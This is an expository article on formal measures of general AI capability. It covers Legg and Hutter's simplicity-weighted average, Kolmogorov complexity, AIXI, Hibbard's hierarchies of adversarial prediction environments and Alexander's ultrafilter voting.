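# Simplicity-weighted averages and success in every environment as measures of general AI capability

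## Agents, environments and program length

In the theory of artificial intelligence, general capability means how well a system does across many different tasks. Chess strength is easy to measure by having the system play chess. General capability is harder to measure because there are endlessly many tasks, such as chess, chess with a rule changed, a maze and a card game. The results on all of them have to be combined into a single judgement, and two people who agree about every result can still disagree about which system is more capable.

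In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter note that if somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. A score based only on chess would miss this difference, so they proposed a weighted average of an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could run. Bill Hibbard proposed a stricter measure, which arranges environments in classes of increasing complexity and finds the highest class in which the agent never fails. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) instead treats environments as voters in an election between two agents.

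Both the average and the ladder of classes need a definition of doing well in one environment and a measure of how complex an environment is.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The agent sends the environment an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far, and the cycle repeats. The environment defines the goal, because its program determines which behaviour earns reward. Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions, as people do when training dogs, because many agents cannot follow instructions.

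Their example is the Two Coins Game. Each round, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses before they settle whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 for a correct guess and $0 otherwise. With fair coins, one head turns up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 every round. If both coins have the same bias and land heads more than two times in three, guessing 2 becomes better, and a good agent would notice this after some rounds and switch.

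An agent is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history of the interaction. An environment is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next pair of observation and reward, given the same history. The definitions don't depend on what happens inside the agent, so a person pressing keys counts as one. Legg and Hutter require that a program be able to compute the environment's probabilities. Environments can still be random. For example, a very short program can state that each toss of a fair coin has probability one half of landing heads, even though no program can predict a long run of tosses.

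An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and leads from then on. If the rounds never end, both totals are infinite and can't show which agent did better.

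The usual fix is discounting, which multiplies each reward by a fixed factor for every step it lies in the future. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42, and an agent gains little by planning more than about 20 steps ahead. Legg and Hutter object that any fixed horizon is too short for some task (looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too little for chess). They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which makes discounting unnecessary. The Two Coins Game would qualify if it were changed to pay half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. With fair coins, always guessing 1 would then have a value of 1/2, and always guessing 0 would have a value of 1/4.

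This puts the choice between early and late rewards into the environment but does not remove it. In the shrinking version of the game, half the money depends on the first guess, which the player makes before seeing any tosses.

### The shortest program

An average over infinitely many environments cannot weight them all equally, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which requires a definition of "simple" that does not depend on what a particular person finds easy.

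Take a string of a trillion zeros. It is enormously long, yet a program of one line can print it: repeat a trillion times, print 0. An irregular string such as 111010110000010…, continued to the same length, offers no such shortcut, and the best program for it more or less has to contain the string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

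K(x) = the smallest length of p, over all programs p that output x.

Most strings are complex in this sense. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

The same definition works for environments, since an environment is something a program computes. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. The Two Coins Game has a low K, while a simulation of a city would presumably have a very high one.

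Program length depends on the programming language, so the theory measures all lengths on one fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A universal computer can run any program, given a suitable description of it. Any other universal machine can imitate the reference machine by using a translator program. Putting the translator in front of a program for the reference machine gives a program for the other machine, so a string's complexity on the other machine exceeds its complexity on the reference machine by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. The same argument limits the difference in the other direction. A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for very complex objects, but it can outweigh everything else for simple ones. Legg and Hutter (2006) concede in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that changing the reference machine can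 change which of two agents scores higher.

No program can compute K, which is a worse defect. The obvious method is to run all programs, shortest first, and wait for one to print the string. But some programs run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. A short program that has been running for a year might still print the string. Searching can therefore lower the estimate of K but cannot, in general, confirm that the estimate is exact.

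Cleverness does not help either. Suppose that a program for K existed. A programmer could then add a few lines that go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. The whole thing might be fifty thousand bits long, and it would print a string that by definition no program under a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so there is no program for K. (If the supposed program is itself longer than a million bits, a larger number than a million restores the argument.)

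Levin complexity, Kt, avoids this problem by counting running time as well as length. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time, and defines Kt as the lowest such sum for any program that produces the object. With logarithms to base 2, a 50-bit program that runs for about a billion steps has a sum of 80, because a billion is roughly 2³⁰. A 70-bit program that does the same job in 32 steps has a lower sum, 75. The trillion zeros have a low K, but their Kt is about 40 bits higher because printing them takes at least a trillion steps.

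The time term also makes Kt computable. Once a search has found a program with a score of 80, any program with a lower score must be shorter than 80 bits and finish within a known number of steps. That leaves finitely many programs to run, each for a limited time, so the search can stop with a definite answer. Legg and Hutter also find Kt intuitive, since few people would call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to finish.

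### Weights that halve with every bit

Solomonoff had already turned program length into probability in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), while working on the problem of prediction. Asked on an IQ test for the number that follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everybody answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it produces 58 for k = 5. Both rules fit the data. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a habit known as Occam's razor.

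A prior is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. The universal prior gives an object of complexity K the weight 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves the weight. An environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets 1/1,024 of the weight of one whose shortest program is 10 bits long. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of length L is likewise 2 to the power −L, so a given short program is more likely to come up than a given long one.

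The theory uses a reference machine whose programs are prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of the weights finite. If every string of bits were a valid program for a different object, the two one-bit strings would have weight 1/2 each, the four two-bit strings would have weight 1/4 each, and so on. Each length would contribute a total of 1, so the sum over all lengths would be infinite. In a prefix-free set, if 0 is a program, every other program starts with 1. For example, the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

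If a coin is tossed until the bits so far spell a valid program, each run of tosses produces at most one program, because no valid program begins with another. The programs are therefore mutually exclusive outcomes of a single experiment, and their probabilities, which serve as the weights, add up to at most 1. Since each value is between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is too. The weights generally add up to less than 1, so calling the sum an "average" is slightly imprecise but harmless.

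### Two scores and three kinds of claim

Legg and Hutter's simplicity-weighted average, Υ, is the sum of an agent's values in all computable environments, with each value multiplied by that environment's universal-prior weight. Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* defines classes of environments that grow as a bound on complexity rises, and measures an agent by the number of the highest class in which it passes every environment. Hibbard bounds computing time in one version and the number of internal states in another, and he suggests Kt as an alternative.

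A toy case shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose there are only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits. Class n contains those with programs of at most n bits, and a value of 0.5 counts as a pass.

| Agent | Value at 1 bit (weight 1/2) | Value at 2 bits (weight 1/4) | Value at 3 bits (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum | Highest class passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
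| Uneven | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Steady | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 3 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

The uneven agent ranks first on the weighted sum, and the steady agent ranks first on classes. The specialist ranks last on both, although it is the only one of the three to master the most complex environment.

Each agent in the table supports a different kind of claim. The weighted sum measures average success, so a good result in one environment can make up for a bad result in another. The class level measures success in every environment up to some bound, so nothing can make up for a failure. The specialist, like Deep Blue, succeeds only in some environment. That is enough to show that a machine can play chess, but it counts for little in either score.

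A single failure disproves the claim that an agent succeeds in every environment, just as a single success proves that it succeeds in at least one. Either result has little effect on a simplicity-weighted average. A 20-bit environment, for example, has about a millionth of the total weight, so even going from complete failure to complete success there changes the average by no more than that.

Legg and Hutter use a thought experiment that shows why someone might prefer an average to a requirement of success in every environment. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and offers them one at a time. A player who says "Yes" gets the note, and a player who says "No" loses it. Any sensible player soon says "Yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, however, the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes". A player who has not spotted the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude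 that a test should reward the sensible policy on average, even though it sometimes leads to disaster. A test that included this game and required success in every environment would fail the sensible player. Whether that is a flaw in the test depends on whether the user cares more about good judgement or survival.

### How the ideas arrived

Solomonoff's 1964 paper grew out of a 1960 report for the Zator Company, which the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* describes as a small research outfit funded mainly by the military. The complexity measure is nonetheless named after Andrey Kolmogorov, who reached it independently a little later. In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test, a set of letter puzzles graded by Kt, and gave it to human subjects. Legg and Hutter sketched their measure in a 2005 poster, defined it in a short report in 2006 and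 published a long treatment in 2007. Hibbard's hierarchy followed in 2011, and *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* adapted it in 2021. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues have since built a complexity-based test for frontier AI models in *SuperARC*.

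## The simplicity-weighted average

Legg and Hutter's measure fits on one line:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent, E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's value in the environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which Legg and Hutter define by numbering all the environments in a list and taking the complexity of μ's number. An environment is therefore simple if a short program can print its number.

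The argument for the formula has four steps, starting from an everyday idea of intelligence and ending with these particular weights. Someone can accept the early steps and still reject the last.

### From an informal definition to the weights

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition ignores what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine did well across a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how it did so.

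Their definition also leaves out efficiency, though several of the definitions they collected include it. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, requires the best use of limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Learning speed still counts, because a slow learner misses early rewards.

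The next step is to interpret "a wide range" as all computable environments. Allowing every possible probability rule would add environments that have no finite description and that no computer could run as tests. Most would also have hardly any structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter add that physicists know of no law of nature that a computer could not in principle simulate, so the restriction probably excludes nothing real. Most computable environments, however, are worlds that nobody will ever encounter.

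The third step is to give some environments more weight than others, because equal weights are impossible with infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter also use the unequal weights to answer critics who cite the No Free Lunch theorem, under which all strategies do equally well when averaged evenly over all problems. The theorem doesn't apply to Υ because Υ isn't an even average.

That leaves the choice of weights. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is in the same position as someone continuing 2, 4, 6, 8: many rules fit what it has seen, and Occam's razor tells it to bet on the simplest. A test should reward agents for betting this way, Legg and Hutter argue, and it will do so on average only if simple environments carry more weight. The universal prior supplies such weights. (The weights follow the complexity of the environment, which is not the same as how hard it is to do well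 there.)

This last step is the least secure of the four. Occam's razor has worked well in the actual world, but that doesn't mean a measure covering every computable world must include it. The economist Charles Manski is among those who reject such weights.

The game with the twenty $10 notes shows what the weights do. With rewards scaled so that all twenty notes together are worth 1, a player who always says "Yes" earns 1 in the plain game, which has no gun. In the gun game he earns 0.6, because he collects twelve notes before the questioner shoots him. A player who says "No" only in the thirteenth round earns 0.95 in both games.

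The program for the gun game presumably needs everything in the plain game's program plus an exception for round 13. If the exception takes ten bits, the gun game has 1/1,024 of the plain game's weight, and always saying "Yes" scores much higher than caution. The cautious player would score higher only if the exception took fewer than three bits. An equally complicated game, in which the questioner shoots anyone who says "No" in round 13, counts further against this sort of caution.

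So the sensible policy gets the higher score although it is fatal in one of the games. The reward scale also helps this policy. Rewards can't fall below 0, so a player who is shot loses only the last eight notes. Someone who thinks death is worse than losing $80 should object to the reward scale first, before the weights.

### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter go through a series of agents to check that Υ ranks them sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest of these, and only an agent that was trying to fail would be likely to do worse. The random agent scores above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it fails to exploit even the simplest regularity.

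Deep Blue's Υ is also very low, because the one environment it masters takes a fairly long program and so has a tiny weight.

The next agent is a simple learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions after each observation. When an observation recurs, the learner takes the action with the highest estimated next reward nine times in ten and acts at random the rest of the time. Legg and Hutter argue that nearly every environment has some structure this agent can use, so it scores higher than both the random agent and Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess. They want a measure of generality to rank the agents this way, though many people will see the ranking as a reason to measure something else.

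The table learner misses some obvious patterns. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 2^(−k) in round k if the agent's action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the table learner can't represent this rule because it ignores its own last action. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can. (Its table has to ignore the exact size of past rewards, since no nonzero reward in this environment occurs twice.) The agent with the longer memory can learn every pattern the other can, and more, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

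Memory doesn't help with planning. In another of their environments, the agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing in round k gives nothing, but the agent then slides down in round k+1 and receives 2^(−k−1). Counting from round 1, an agent that keeps climbing and sliding earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, while an agent that always rests earns 1/16. Both table learners choose actions by the next reward alone, so they stay at the bottom apart from their occasional random moves. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards will climb.

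None of these comparisons is a proof. In the alternating game, for example, the simple table learner may well do worse than the random agent. After a change of action has paid off, the learner credits the new action instead of the change, so it tends to repeat the action and earn nothing, whereas the random agent changes half the time by chance. The claim that the learner has the higher Υ is about the total over all environments, which nobody has computed. Legg and Hutter say that for more complicated agents it is usually difficult to establish which of two has the higher score. They even wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling input from the human senses.

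The top of the scale is easier to identify. It is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment the probability 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probabilities of environments that predicted the observation and lowers the others. It then calculates the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over the environments that are still possible, and takes the first step of the best one.

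AIXI has the highest weighted total, Υ, of any agent, but not the highest value in every environment. For example, if there are only two environments, with programs 3 and 5 bits long, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Each environment has two levers and gives a single reward of 1, which only the first pull can earn. The left lever earns it in the simpler environment and the right lever in the other. AIXI therefore pulls the left lever and has a Υ of 1/8. An agent that always pulls the right lever has a Υ of 1/32, but it beats AIXI in the second environment by 1 to 0.

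AIXI's top score was expected, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. The score therefore isn't independent evidence that either AIXI or Υ captures intelligence. AIXI does show what a perfect score would take, and no computer could achieve one, because K isn't computable.

Υ can also be read as a single test. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under some technical conditions, any measure that averages performance over environments equals, up to a constant factor, performance in a single environment. That environment in effect picks one of the others at random at the start, with probability proportional to its weight, and behaves like it from then on.

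A fixed game with no randomness can't replace the lottery. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* points out that for any agent in such a game, a second agent could make the same moves without observing anything and earn the same reward. In a lottery, the second agent would have to make the same moves whichever environment came up.

Alexander and colleagues also mix agents by having a new agent pick one of several others at random before the start and then act as that one throughout. The new agent's Υ is the weighted average of theirs, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest.

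### How much the complex environments weigh

Hibbard objects that performance in easy environments counts for more in Υ than performance in difficult ones, which isn't how people judge human intelligence. Environments with long programs are usually harder, and they have less weight. He points out that for any number ε above zero, however small, all but finitely many environments together count for less than ε, while a single simple environment can count for much more.

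The mathematical claim is correct, but it has little to do with Occam's razor. Whenever the weights have a finite sum, some finite set of environments carries almost all of the total, even if the highest weights go to environments with million-bit programs. The strength of the objection depends on how large that set is. If it contains only a few trivial games, Υ is a poor measure of general capability, but if it extends to environments as complicated as a city, the objection is much weaker.

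Samuel Alexander writes in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that an agent's Υ depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 or less. Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they suggest estimating Υ by running the shortest programs first, because these "contribute by far the greatest to the sum". Each 101-bit environment has a weight of only 2^(−101), but there are a great many of them, and neither claim takes account of how many.

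Level n is the set of all environments of complexity n. An empty or nearly empty level can be merged with its neighbours, which changes the results below by at most a constant factor. If level n contained 2^n environments, one for each string of n bits, every level would have a total weight of 1 and the sum over all levels would be infinite, which prefix-free programs rule out.

The actual number is smaller. Chaitin, in *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory*, calls prefix-free programs self-delimiting because the machine can determine where a program ends from the program itself. Some of the bits in an n-bit program must therefore encode its length. The most compact way to do this is to begin with the shortest program for the number n, which takes K(n) bits. The machine runs that program to get n, the length of the whole program, and then reads the remaining n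 − K(n) bits. These bits can be chosen freely, in 2^(n−K(n)) ways, and each choice produces a different string. So there are at least about that many strings of complexity up to n.

The level weights add up to at most 1, and a program that runs forever can approximate them from below with increasing accuracy. By a basic theorem about the universal prior, no such weighting can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor, so level n has no more than about 2^(n−K(n)) strings. The same count applies to environments, because every string x corresponds to an environment of about the same complexity, such as one that rewards the agent for typing x.

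Level n as a whole therefore weighs about

2^(n−K(n)) × 2^(−n) = 2^(−K(n)).

The exponent is now K(n), the complexity of the number n, which is far smaller than n. A bound in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) implies that K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. For n = 1,000,000, this is about 29 bits plus the constant. A single environment on level one million weighs 2^(−1,000,000), but the whole level weighs at least about 2^(−29), up to a constant factor.

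The weights don't fall steadily from level to level, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. *Second Quantized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2008) gives the example of 2^(2^(2^n)), which a machine can compute from n, so its description needs only about log n bits plus a constant. Level 2^(2^(2^10)), a number far too long to write out, therefore has the same weight as level 10, up to a constant factor.

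The total weight above level C therefore shrinks more slowly, as C grows, than any computable rate. Given a formula for a proposed rate, a short program can use it to specify a level so high that the rate is tiny there. The weight of that level depends only on the length of the program, so it exceeds the proposed rate. Hibbard is right that for every ε there is a level beyond which the total weight is less than ε, but as ε shrinks, that level rises faster than any computable function.

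Nobody can compute the true level weights, so this illustration instead gives level n the weight 1/(n (log₂ n)²), starting from n = 2. This is 2^(−K(n)) with K(n) replaced by the upper bound above, without its constant. The true weights are therefore never smaller than these by more than a constant factor. They also aren't always much larger: an exercise in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) is to show that K(n) exceeds log n + log log n + log log log n for infinitely many n.

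With the stand-in weights, about half of the total lies on level 2, so simple environments dominate. But about 20% of the total lies above level 10, 10% above level 100 and 5% above level 10,000. Each time the level is squared, the share above it roughly halves, so the share doesn't fall to 1% until about level 10²⁰. If the weight instead halved from each level to the next, less than one part in 10²⁹ of the total would lie above level 100.

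These percentages are not estimates of the real ones, because the constants depend on the reference machine. A machine could be built to put nearly all the weight on a few short programs, so Alexander's claim about complexity 100 may be true on some machines, but the formula alone doesn't imply it.

Even a heavy tail affects a comparison only if agents can get different rewards there, which depends on what the complex environments are like. For example, in one family of environments, each is a combination lock: the agent sees nothing and gets a reward of 1 if its opening moves spell out a string x followed by an end marker. In another family, each environment is an echo test, where the agent sees x and gets a reward of 1 for typing it back. Each family has one environment for every string, so each has a substantial share of the weight on every level.

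Hibbard's objection holds in full for locks, because no agent can earn much credit from the complex ones. The end marker ensures that any one sequence of first moves opens at most one lock. Whether an agent bets on a single string or spreads its chances over several, its values in all the locks therefore add up to at most 1. Each lock above level C has a weight below 2^(−C), so the agent's total credit from all of these locks is also below 2^(−C), up to a constant factor.

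In the echo tests, a short program with enough memory earns 1 every time, whether x has ten bits or ten million. An agent that remembers only its last two rounds fails nearly all the long tests. The gap between their averages therefore includes the weight of the long tests, which may be large.

Mastering one complex environment therefore adds almost nothing to Υ, so Deep Blue's score would barely rise if it played chess even better. But a skill that works in a vast number of complex environments may add a good deal. Anyone who thinks a single hard achievement should count can still object to Υ as Hibbard does, but his complaint doesn't establish that complex environments have negligible weight as a group.

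### Letting the environments vote

One way to stop simple environments from dominating is to use only finitely many environments and weight them differently. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a modified measure with a finite set, but Hibbard objects that any such measure will fail to distinguish agents above some level of ability. Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* replaces the numerical score with a vote among environments on which of two agents is more intelligent. Each environment votes for the agent that earned more reward there, or for a tie if they earned the same.

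The size of a win makes no difference, so earning 10,000 more reward than a rival in some environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times as large, so the size of a margin means little.

The votes still have to produce a winner. With a finite number of voters, Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any reasonable method. If a method respects unanimous preferences and ranks two candidates based only on how the voters rank those two, then one voter is a dictator. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann found in 1972 that a method without a dictator is possible with infinitely many voters. It uses an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which groups of voters are large enough to win. The empty group never wins, and adding voters to a winning group keeps it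 winning. If two groups both win, so does the group of voters who belong to both. For every group, either that group wins or everyone outside it does. An ultrafilter is "free" if no single voter can win alone.

The resulting comparison is consistent in that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. But it overcorrects the bias towards simple environments. With a free ultrafilter, no finite group of voters can win, and a winning group still wins after losing finitely many voters. If each environment has one vote, the environments with complexity up to any fixed limit, even a trillion, have no influence, because there are only finitely many of them. An agent could therefore fail in every environment that anyone will ever run and still beat an agent that succeeded in all of them.

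The voting rule also gives strange results for combined agents. Suppose an agent acts as A when its first observation is an even number and as B when it is odd. If A is much better in the even environments and B in the odd ones, the combined agent ought to be better than either, and its Υ usually would be higher. Under the voting rule, however, it always ties with one of them, because either the even environments or the odd ones are a winning group, and the combined agent performs exactly like A or B throughout that group.

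In return, Alexander can prove general theorems. For example, if A beats A′ and B beats B′, then the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. He doubts that anyone will prove interesting results of this kind about Υ. But his method has a severe practical drawback. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, and also that nobody can exhibit one. The choice of ultrafilter doesn't affect the result when one agent earns more in all but finitely many environments, but it can when each agent wins infinitely often. Υ isn't computable either, but it has a formula that test designers can try to approximate.

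### Υ as a yardstick for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote almost two decades after they introduced Υ, examines how AI might develop beyond human level. To compare how advanced different systems are, it uses Υ more loosely than the original work did, as the model for a single scale of general intelligence.

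They mark three points on this scale. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI, artificial superintelligence, means a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually everything people do. For example, if tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts worked on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, an ASI would reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The end of the scale is AIXI, which better and better systems could approach but never reach.

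Nobody has calculated Υ for any of this. Genewein and colleagues call their use of the score "not literal" and define AGI and ASI by comparison with people. They say the exact thresholds don't matter much as long as AGI and ASI have significantly different scores. They take from Υ the idea of a continuum with a known upper end, which helps them argue that human level is not a natural stopping point.

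They also explain how to compare AIXI fairly with a language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, while a language model has already been trained. A fair test would therefore compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training method together, or give AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a more specialised system could beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set of tasks broadens towards the full range that Υ covers.

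Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure if the aim is to build systems useful in this one. They consider restricting the set to tasks of current or future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they suggest that a softer version could make such tasks more probable without excluding the rest.

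An AGI and an ASI would presumably both do well in most very simple environments, so much of the difference between their scores would have to come from complex ones. If Alexander is right that environments of complexity up to 100 almost entirely determine the score, a system that outperforms ten thousand experts might have a Υ only slightly above that of an ordinary person. If complex environments together carry real weight, and the stronger system's skills work in many of them, the gap could be substantial. The paper assumes a significant gap, but nobody has shown that Υ would produce one.

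## Requiring success in every environment of a class

Unlike Υ, a class level gives an agent no way to make up for a failure. To define a class level, a designer chooses a way of measuring the complexity of environments and a standard for passing a single environment. Class n contains every environment of complexity n or less, and the level of an agent π is

L(π) = the largest n such that π passes every environment in class n.

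An agent that fails any environment in class 1 has level 0, and an agent that succeeds in every environment has an infinite level. Each class contains all the lower ones, so an agent that fails an environment in class 5 also fails every higher class. If complexity is measured in whole numbers, an agent's level is one less than the complexity of the simplest environment it fails. Its results in more complex environments don't affect its level.

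Hibbard's 2011 measure is a class level for one kind of environment. He wanted to correct two faults he saw in Υ. It gives complex environments little weight, and it counts rewards from the first step, whereas people get time to learn a task before anyone judges their intelligence by it.

### A game between two programs

All of Hibbard's environments are opponents in a single game, adversarial sequence prediction. In each round, two programs choose 0 or 1 without seeing each other's choice. The agent, called the predictor, wins the round if the two bits match, and the environment, called the evader, wins if they differ. Each then sees what the other chose, and the game continues forever. The predictor passes if, after some round, it never loses again, no matter how many rounds it lost before then.

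Hibbard introduced this version of the game in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* in 2008. Legg had studied programs that predict fixed sequences, such as the binary digits of π. Hibbard added an opponent because realistic environments contain competitors who gain when an agent's predictions fail. The new game includes Legg's problem as a special case, because an evader that ignores the predictions produces a fixed sequence.

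The game has an older history as iterated matching pennies. Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, trace it to Scriven, who used it to argue that humans are inherently unpredictable, and to Lewis and Richardson, who refuted him.

A player who tosses a fair coin in every round wins half the rounds whatever the opponent does. A predictor that plays this way doesn't pass, because it keeps losing rounds forever. Hibbard's players are deterministic programs and can't toss coins. A predictor could therefore win every round if it knew the evader's program and had time to run it, but it doesn't know which evader it faces.

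Hibbard's pass standard is strict because it requires a predictor to eventually stop making errors. Suppose a predictor errs only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. It makes only 20 errors in the first million rounds, and its share of correct predictions approaches 100%. It still fails Hibbard's standard because its errors never stop, but Brand and Dowe would give it a perfect score because they score players by the share of rounds they win in the long run.

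### Classes by running time

In Hibbard's first version, an evader can be any program that always produces a next bit, and evaders are classed by how long they take. For a function f, the set E_f contains the evaders that, from some round on, take fewer than f(n) steps to produce their nth bit. An evader may take longer after some predictions than after others. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, by Samuel Alexander and Hibbard, corrects a minor error in the original definition by counting the longest time over all possible histories of the same length.

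Hibbard's Proposition 1 is that for any computable increasing function f, there is a predictor that passes against every evader in E_f. In round n, the predictor runs every program up to a length limit that rises with n, giving each program a number of steps set by f. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match what the evader has played so far. Its prediction is the next bit from the first remaining program in a fixed order.

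Once the limits are high enough, the evader's own program always remains. A program earlier in the order may cause an error, but the error shows that it isn't the evader, and the predictor discards it for good. Only finitely many programs come earlier, so the errors eventually stop.

For every f, the same method gives an evader that works out what the predictor will play and plays the opposite. This evader eventually wins every round against all predictors that run within time f. This doesn't contradict the result for predictors, because each winner needs more computing time than the opponents it beats. Hibbard calls the game an arms race in computing resources.

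To get numbered levels, he uses the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions a program can compute with ordinary arithmetic and loops whose number of repetitions is set before they begin. They include n², 2ⁿ and far faster-growing functions. Even 2ⁿ is a generous time limit, because for n above 400 it exceeds the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate of all the operations the universe can have performed so far, about 10¹²⁰.

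Someone can put all the primitive recursive functions in a list g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on. The time limit for level m is then

f_m(k) = the largest value that any of g₁, …, g_m takes at any number up to k.

Class m contains the evaders whose running time eventually stays below f_m. Hibbard suggests beginning the list with slow-growing functions, so that the measure can distinguish weak agents. The first hundred would be the constants 1 to 100, and the next hundred would be k, 2k, 3k and so on up to 100k. An evader that takes 2k steps in round k would be missing from class 102, where the limit for large k is 2k, but would enter at class 103, where the limit is 3k.

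For every level, some agent can reach it with a running time that stays below a primitive recursive function. This follows from Proposition 2, about the brute-force predictor. If the predictor's time limit f is primitive recursive, it runs a known number of programs for a known number of steps, so its running time is primitive recursive too.

But no such agent reaches every level, which is the other half of Hibbard's Proposition 3. For any agent of this kind, there is an evader that contains a copy of the agent's program, computes each prediction and plays the opposite. The evader takes longer than the agent, but its running time also stays below some primitive recursive function. That function is somewhere on the list, so the evader belongs to some class. The agent loses every round against it and can't pass that class or any higher one. (Legg had already proved a related limit for predictors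 of fixed sequences.)

An agent whose running time grows faster than every primitive recursive function can pass all the classes. The measure gives every agent that passes them all an infinite level, so it can't distinguish between these agents.

Hibbard's measure also isn't computable. Alexander and Hibbard show this with a predictor built around an arbitrary program M. The predictor guesses 1 in every round until M halts, and from then on it plays like some predictor of a higher level. If M halts, the bad early rounds don't count and the predictor gets the higher level. If M never halts, the predictor has the low level of an agent that always guesses 1. A program that could compare the two levels could therefore determine whether M halts, and no program can do that for every M. The proof works because Hibbard's measure ignores early errors, so a predictor may still get a high level however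 badly it has played so far.

### Classes by number of states

Hibbard regards his second version as more realistic, because current physics implies that the universe contains only a finite amount of information. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) again cites Lloyd, this time for a limit of 10¹²⁰ bits in the observable universe, and argues that definitions in AI can do without infinite sets. Alexander disagrees in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. He points out that computer scientists accept Turing machines with infinite memory, and that without them computer science would be full of arbitrary decisions about how much memory an ideal computer has.

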